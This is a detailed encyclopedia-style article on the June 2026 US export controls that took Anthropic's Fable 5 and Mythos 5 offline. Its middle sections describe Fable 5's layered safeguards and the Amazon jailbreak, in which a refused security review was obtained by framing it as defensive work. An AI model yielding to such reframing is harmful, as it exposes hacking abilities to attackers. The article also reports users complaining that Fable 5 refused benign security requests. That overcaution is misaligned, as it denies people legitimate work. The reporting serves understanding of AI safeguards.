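# US government restrictions on releasing Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading AI models, June and July 2026

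## Ratcliffe's remark and the situation in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use the newest artificial intelligence models of two American companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. (A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any entity not organised in the United States.) Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to customers whom the White House had approved. On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared such models to "digital nuclear weapons", and several news outlets took the remark as a defence of the restrictions.

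### The speech of 30 June

Ratcliffe, who seldom speaks in public, was addressing a summit in Washington that day held by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business and a longtime supplier to the CIA. In the prepared text, which the agency later published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he recalls talking with many of the president's national security and economic advisers about the impact of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the moment. He adds in passing that it would not be "misplaced" to liken what these models can do to "digital nuclear weapons".

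In one version of the remark, reported in Chinese by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *美国中情局局长：白宫将人工智能视为数字核武器* (2026), Ratcliffe says the capabilities would be comparable to digital nuclear weapons if people used them improperly. Neither the prepared text nor the quotation in The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*, a close account of the speech as delivered, includes that condition. He did depart slightly from his script. The news agency AFP's English report, Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), has an ellipsis in the middle of the quotation, but AFP's Portuguese version has only a harmless aside at that point ("as we have already mentioned"). My best guess is that "misplaced" was mistranslated as "misused" somewhere between English and Chinese.

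That is conjecture, though, and the condition is already partly implied, because a capability works as a weapon only when someone uses it as one.

In his prepared text, Ratcliffe did not mention the restrictions, Anthropic, OpenAI, export controls or limits on launching models. The companies he named were SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell, whose leaders he had invited to the CIA. The Record's account of the speech as delivered does not mention the restrictions, and neither does the other detailed report, FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*.

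Most of the speech is about getting technology into the CIA faster. Ratcliffe said that before he took over, the agency could need 24 months to acquire new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. The goal is now six months for most purchases, and the agency had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He had also reorganised the agency. According to FedScoop, a new Directorate of Mission Systems handles cybersecurity and data infrastructure, while the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which he had raised in rank, handles offensive cyber work. An Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.

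Ratcliffe's attitude to risk is striking, given what people later read into the speech. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said, and he promised that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course. He made the nuclear comparison right after warning that AI progress around the world raises the stakes in competition with adversaries, and just before promising to get the best tools to CIA officers. In that context, it reads as a reason for the CIA to master the models quickly. Insurance Journal (2026) also reported it as an argument that the United States must hurry because rivals are pursuing AI too.

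It was journalists who linked Ratcliffe's remark to the restrictions. AFP's Portuguese version, Estado de Minas' *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA como 'armas nucleares'* (2026), mentioned the remark alongside the order to Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6, and noted that he spoke just as the Trump administration had sharply changed its AI policy for national security reasons. AFP did not call the speech a defence of that change, but Thanh Hà's *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, written for a Vietnamese news site, said the comparison defended the administration's stance. A French technology site put the same interpretation in its headline, *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang*.

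The inference is reasonable. Ratcliffe traced the comparison to talks among the president's advisers, so people close to these decisions were evidently discussing models in those terms. A government can also rush to adopt a technology while trying to keep it from others. But the speech is weak evidence of why the Commerce Department or the White House acted.

Half of the policy that Ratcliffe was supposedly defending ended on the day of his speech. Thanh Hà reported that Anthropic announced on X that day that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and that the company would start restoring access the next day. AFP's Portuguese story still described Fable 5 as offline.

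He repeated the comparison at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, on 5 December 2026. Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek report published two days later, reports that he again called advanced AI systems digital nuclear weapons but this time emphasized China, saying that the technological race between the US and China would settle the global balance of power and that Washington had to keep its lead. AI did not dominate his appearances that weekend. An Associated Press story about a wide-ranging interview with him, PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), led with Ukraine and Iran.

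### What a frontier model is, and how people use one

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for an international summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The term is therefore relative, and an unchanged model can stop qualifying within months as more capable ones are released.

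A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it on suitable hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers under their control. Customers send requests to these servers over the internet, through an app or their own software. The servers run each request through the model and send back the answer, but not the weights.

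This arrangement leaves the company with a good deal of control. It can close an account or, as Anthropic did on 12 June, turn a model off worldwide. It can also add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as potentially harmful. Users sometimes find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past these safeguards. The company can then adjust the safeguards without recalling anything from customers.

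None of this holds for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot take back the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, so leading developers promise in their safety policies to protect weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the evaluation group METR.

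A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Ratcliffe gave no examples when he complained that adversaries "steal and manipulate" American advances, but American AI companies have this sort of case in mind when they talk about theft.

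Chinese developers were not far behind. Axios noted in late June that a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. Axios counted GLM-5.2 among China's open-source models, which US orders to American companies do not restrict.

### Models that find software flaws

The worry in 2026 was mainly about cybersecurity. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or take over a machine. Finding these used to take scarce experts a lot of time. A model that reads code well can do much of this work quickly and on many programs at once.

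Defenders and attackers would both start by using such a model to find flaws in software. The software maker then has to write a repair and get it onto every machine that runs the program, which can take months in a hospital or a power company. The attacker only has to write an attack and find one machine that nobody has updated. Giving everyone access to a capable model might well make software safer in the long run but still lead to more successful attacks in the first few months.

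Anthropic responded in April 2026 by giving defenders a head start. It limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says* (2026) described the fanfare around the model's ability to detect countless bugs, and reported that security researchers were both excited and cautious. Some of them warned that such software could make attacks easier. Mythos and rivals such as GPT-5.5 had already led to emergency briefings for lawmakers. The CIA official quoted in the title, who helped run the agency's digital innovation directorate, nonetheless called himself "bullish" about the opportunities.

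This kind of head start lasts only until somebody else offers a similar model more widely, and it helps mainly the organisations on the list. Governments were still worried on 23 June, when Sputnik reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI would increase cyber threats in the coming months.

By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it marketed as its most capable models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported the launch on 9 June and the government's intervention a few days later. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so that approved cyber defenders can do work that Fable 5's safeguards would block.

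A member of the public who gets completely past Fable 5's safeguards has roughly what Mythos 5 offers a vetted defender. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, so it exposes far less than a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. According to Chow, officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards before the Commerce Department stepped in.

### The policy before June

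The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported doubts about how the United States would police the most powerful AI systems. The intervention surprised people partly because the administration had until then mostly wanted to police these systems less. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. A new order three days later made American dominance in AI the goal and told agencies to look for rules that hindered it.

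The government also dropped the Biden administration's last big export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, stayed shut out. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

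The administration had discarded a general rule on exporting model weights that was published in advance and set a numerical threshold. Thirteen months later, the same department used export controls against two named models from one company, three days after their launch.

The administration's approach had not been entirely hands-off. It kept controls on advanced chips, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. In 2026 it went further with Executive Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities. The administration already supported close scrutiny of these models, but it had not stopped a company from offering one until June.

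Anthropic was also in a separate fight with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Defense Department moved to drop the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, according to Insurance Journal. Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law; the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. This dispute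 concerned what the military may do with Claude, whereas the June order concerned who may use two particular models, but officials sometimes linked the two. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line, and in the same interview ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

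### Dates

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5. | Chow |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users. | The Irish Times |
| 26 June | The government lets an approved group of US partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stays offline. | Estado de Minas |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to partners whom the White House has approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that he does not consider the process optimal. | Estado de Minas; Thanh Hà |
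| 30 June | Ratcliffe speaks at the AWS summit. Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the controls. | Ratcliffe; Thanh Hà |
| 1 July | Anthropic's announced date for starting to restore access. | Thanh Hà |

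## The report of a safeguard failure that set off the order

The Commerce Department acted on 12 June after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic and the administration agree on these facts but disagree about how serious the failure was, which depends partly on what the safeguards were supposed to stop.

### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

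Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that without the safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5 in areas such as cybersecurity. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted the day the controls ended.

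Anthropic used several layers of safeguards and did not expect any one of them to be sufficient on its own. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, used classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's responses, and searched past use for patterns of misuse.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

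Cybersecurity requests are hard to screen because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorted the requests into benign, ambiguous (such as finding vulnerabilities) and harmful (such as building a chain of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a flaw). It set the classifiers to block ambiguous and harmful requests, as well as requests that were probably benign but carried a small chance of harm.

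Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Users noticed the refusals at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive security research team at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

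Screening requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over many of them. Anthropic therefore decided to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' services, SecurityBrief Asia reported. The stored records would help it spot such attacks, study new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms, and it promised not to train new models on them. Anthropic admitted that the policy had real downsides with customers. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it offered businesses other safeguards that it said could protect them as well as storing nothing would, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

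### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin also means that a user who gets just past the classifiers may reach only something that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. The company calls this a minor jailbreak, a category that includes some cases where the user reaches ambiguous behaviour. An attacker with a narrow harmful jailbreak reaches something dangerous but needs another trick for the next step, whereas a universal jailbreak works for the next step too.

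Anthropic never promised to prevent all jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said it had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

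Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding became milder. On 12 June it described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". On 30 June, using the finer scale, it classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. That reading is defensible but not obvious. The Amazon researchers got the model to find vulnerabilities, which is Anthropic's own example of an ambiguous request. In one case they also got it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to the harmful end. Anthropic drew the lines between the categories itself, so the label alone should not persuade anyone who doubts the company's judgement.

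### Who told whom what

Only a few steps in the sequence are sourced to documents or named people. Anthropic published its two accounts, Bloomberg obtained a copy of the Commerce Department's letter, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, gave the administration's version on X on 13 June. Anthropic's accounts establish that Amazon researchers wrote a report, that the government learned of it, and that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. For most of the calls in between, journalists relied on unnamed people, many close to one of the parties.

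The trouble started before the launch. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later told them about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. This account comes from The Washington Post, as cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Other outlets named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

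Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access at the government's request. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this affair, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a person close to Anthropic said the company revoked access without any such threat.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing the administration for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This is the closest the press has come to reporting an earlier attempt to stop the launch, and officials may never have raised it with Anthropic as an objection. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person close to the company said it had told the government the planned date several times and officials did not object. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval, but administration officials say it failed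 to honour the president's recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took the Post's story to mean that Amazon's findings were only the last straw. It also noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Amazon's role looks smaller if the NSA already wanted controls, but Bezos's ownership doesn't make the story wrong.

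Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 13 June that traced the bypass to Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic later confirmed this. Some early coverage had credited officials with finding it. Amazon was an unlikely source of trouble for Anthropic because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests.

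According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and reportedly stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

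The account of a chance conversation comes from two people familiar with Amazon. This version suits Amazon, because it turns a complaint against a business partner into a passing remark. Axios's sources described something more deliberate. They said that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's public statement does not settle which account is right. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

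The accounts of Friday differ more. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration let Anthropic choose between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

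That difference matters for the charge that Anthropic would not cooperate. Sacks alleged that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported the allegation as a refusal to fix the flaw or pull the model. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

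Both sides may be describing the same conversations. The source at Anthropic said that its officials told the government the technique was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. This could easily have sounded like a refusal to someone who wanted the model offline by mid-afternoon. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

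The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Sometime that day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Amodei on President Trump's instructions, told him to resolve the issue quickly and warned him that the letter was coming. A US official gave this account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Gizmodo assumed this referred to the South Korean firm, which seems likely. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not brought up Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic's responses on Friday addressed only some of the White House's concerns.

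### How much the bypass gave away

Few outsiders saw Amazon's report in June. One was Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. She is the founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but gave related help when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work. They still had to do several more steps by hand.

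Anthropic gave a similar summary, saying that the model found a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

This falls well short of what had made Mythos alarming. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers worked with flaws that were already catalogued or that they had planted themselves. Mythos could find unknown flaws in code that experts had examined for decades, then combine them into an attack without human help, according to Herrera and Nolan. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was also the first model to complete both of the simulated hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute uses.

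Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic listed for the working demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. An attacker who used the bypass for these tasks would have gained only what other models already offered. Kimi K2.7 is open-source, so taking Fable 5 offline could not stop attackers from using Kimi for that help.

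The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass added no capability in this case. It is little guide to how far the same technique could have gone on harder problems, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do does not separate a strong model from a weak one. Testing whether the technique gave access to Mythos-level skills would require problems that only Mythos can solve, and Anthropic does not describe such a test. It also does not state how many attempts each model had or how much code each had to search. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program.

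The comparison also cannot rule out a worse bypass that nobody has reported. The thousands of hours of testing before the launch are better evidence on whether one exists, because the testers were looking for such bypasses. But Amazon's researchers found a gap within about two days of the launch. The earlier testers had either missed it or seen similar gaps and judged them tolerable.

Moussouris criticized the government more harshly than Anthropic did. She thought there was no bypass at all, because defenders need to be able to ask a model for this kind of help. This is hard to accept as a description of Fable 5, because the model had refused a closely related request and Anthropic itself treats the behaviour as something its safeguards should have blocked. Her prediction that any fix would make the model worse for defenders is better supported. The improved classifier that Anthropic later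 trained blocks the technique, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Other security specialists reached similar conclusions with less information. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

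Moussouris noted that colleagues who signed the letter had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is good evidence of what security teams already do with AI but much weaker evidence of what Amazon found. The claim that these models are not uniquely good is in tension with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic argued that Fable 5's safeguards kept users from accessing those abilities.

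Amazon has not publicly explained why the finding worried it. People familiar with its concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried that Fable 5 would write proofs of concept, short programs that show how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use these programs to understand flaws and check repairs, but attackers can use them as a starting point.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. A US official later said that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS NewsHour that officials feared users could get past safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic mentions biological weapons when describing Amazon's report.

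One administration official explained to Axios why the success of other models at the same tasks was not reassuring. The administration did not regard those models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more dangerous than the same gap in GPT-5.5, even if both models give identical answers, because a larger gap in Fable 5 would expose much greater capabilities. Anthropic's comparison does not address that argument because it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained.

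But the argument needs some reason to think a larger gap was likely, and officials have publicly offered little. The public technical assessments differ. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes after the order inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

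## What the order to Anthropic required and why both models went dark

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick sent Dario Amodei a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it let Fable 5 or Mythos 5 leave the United States or reach a foreign person. By every published account, the letter contained no instruction about jailbreaks or safeguards. The government kept it private, so at first people knew it mainly from Anthropic's summary. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, which showed that the summary was imprecise about whom the order covered. Anthropic had written "any foreign national", which seems to include permanent residents and leaves out Americans living abroad. The letter exempted permanent residents and covered Americans living abroad.

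### The terms of the letter

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the one-sentence main requirement in full. "Until further notice," Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". An individually validated licence normally covers a particular transaction with a named recipient, which suits a shipment of chips better than an online service that thousands of customers sign up for.

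The acts that needed a licence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, were:

- sending or taking the model out of the United States in any manner (an export);
- sending or taking it from one foreign country to another (a reexport);
- passing it on within a single foreign country (an in-country transfer);
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export).

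Lutnick also included deemed reexports, in which someone abroad reveals a controlled item to a national of a third country.

Lutnick applied all this to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The word "model" mattered because customers never receive the weights. A control on the weights alone would have missed ordinary users and caught mainly Anthropic's own foreign employees, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out before the order's text was public. Lutnick instead named the models themselves and treated access over the internet as a release. Both steps were new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a customer soon challenged their legality in court.

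Journalists who had seen the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. But in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

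The regulation he cited explains most of the difference. It lets BIS, the department's export control office, require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with a foreign military's intelligence service. Lutnick invoked that risk but gave no supporting facts and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Officials told Anthropic in conversation that a jailbreak was the reason for the decision, and the company complained that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

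The ground given in the letter also differs from the concern about Amazon's finding. A Chinese intelligence officer with a false account could have used the bypass, but Lutnick did not make that connection in the letter, as far as published accounts show. On 18 June four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked him for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the tests behind it, and whether other public models had the same capability.

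Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing office elsewhere in the department. He did not say what the evaluation found.

Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online portal, noting the letter in a box for additional information. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

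### How is-informed letters normally work

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an is-informed letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence for transactions that previously didn't require one. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Typically the department suspects that particular customers in China are involved in weapons work, so the exporter needs permission to ship to them but can keep selling to everyone else. A public rule often follows.

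The tool appeals to officials because it is quick. BIS does not have to propose a rule and wait for comments, or get the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off, as they do when they review licence applications. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and maintained that it did not have to.

The letter to Anthropic was far broader than this. The regulation behind it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, even a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the stated risk some factual basis, but they found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence regardless of country or use. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department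 had also never before used the other power Lutnick cited, a provision on emerging technologies in the 2018 export control law.

One argument for the order's breadth, which Lutnick did not make, is that an intelligence service could easily evade an order limited to China and Russia by opening an account through a front company in a friendly country. But a limit on foreigners would do little to stop it from using an American front company.

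### Whom the order covered

Either the destination or the person alone could trigger the letter's restrictions. The table applies both triggers to four people, under the letter's assumption that using a model over the internet counts as receiving it.

| Who | A foreign person? | Did Anthropic need a licence to give access? |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian developer in Toronto | Yes | Yes, on both grounds: the destination is abroad and the user is a foreign person. |
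| An Indian engineer working for Anthropic in California on a work visa | Yes | Yes. Access would be a deemed export to India. |
| An Indian citizen in California who is a US permanent resident | No | No. |
| A US citizen living in Paris | No | Yes, on the plain wording, because the destination is outside the United States. |

The last case is the least certain, because Anthropic's summary and most press reports mentioned only foreigners. But Lutnick wrote "any destination worldwide", and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the letter, described controls on any location outside the United States and on foreign persons within it. A permanent resident traveling abroad would have been in the same position as the American in Paris.

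Companies can also be foreign persons. A Japanese bank is one, but a subsidiary it has incorporated in New York is not. The subsidiary's Japanese staff on work visas are still foreign persons, so the subsidiary could have lawfully used Fable 5 only by denying those employees access to it.

### From a limit on foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick did not require a licence for American citizens in the United States, but Anthropic cut them off anyway because it could not reliably separate Americans from everyone else.

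Export controls usually apply to things that officials can count, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes enforcement as tracking physical inventories by serial number. An AI company has much less information to work with. A user's internet address gives a rough location, which the user can disguise, and doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, so it could filter by location to some extent, but the second trigger required it to know the nationality of users inside the United States.

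Business customers made this even harder. When a company builds Fable 5 into its own software, Anthropic can see which company's account sent a request but not who typed it. That person might be an employee, a contractor in another country or one of the company's own customers. A single mistake could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution.

According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, Anthropic explained that it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. With a few weeks to prepare, it could perhaps have restricted the models to organisations that had checked their own staff, and the government's later exemption for Mythos 5 used a list of approved organisations.

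But the government seems to have intended the shutdown. According to one US official, who spoke to Axios after the dispute was over, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. That account fits officials' requests throughout the afternoon that Anthropic withdraw the models from everyone.

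If that is right, the government wanted the models off the American market too, and limited foreign access because that was the power it had. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed ten days earlier, gave the government no means of stopping a launch, as The Irish Times noted. Export law let the Commerce Department act within hours, but only against exports and foreign persons. Because nationality was difficult to check, the limits on foreign access led to the models being shut off for Americans as well.

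Officials described different conditions for ending the ban. One told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. Another told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that patching the jailbreak could resolve the matter. Anthropic could work on a patch, but it had no control over how quickly federal agencies secured their own systems.

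### The evening of 12 June and the 90-minute deadline

The programmer Simon Willison still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time, and set up a script to send it a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58, but at 9:59 he got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

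That was more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., which seems inconsistent with reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. No published account of the letter includes such a deadline. The 90-minute figure comes from the early-afternoon phone call that the source at Anthropic described. Some later reports confused the call with the letter.

It is unclear whether there was a deadline, because every account of one comes from people at or close to Anthropic. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official said export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". After the article appeared, a person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline", and no details of the threat.

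Both versions would fit an opening ultimatum followed by an afternoon of argument. According to someone close to the company, officials first asked for Amodei at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. He then took part in three calls with a total of about six senior officials. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, he asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials probably did set the deadline verbally, but they did not act as soon as it ran out.

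### Anthropic's first statement

Anthropic responded publicly the same night. It said it would comply with what it called a legal directive, apologised to customers, and described the affair as a misunderstanding it was trying to clear up. It did not announce a lawsuit.

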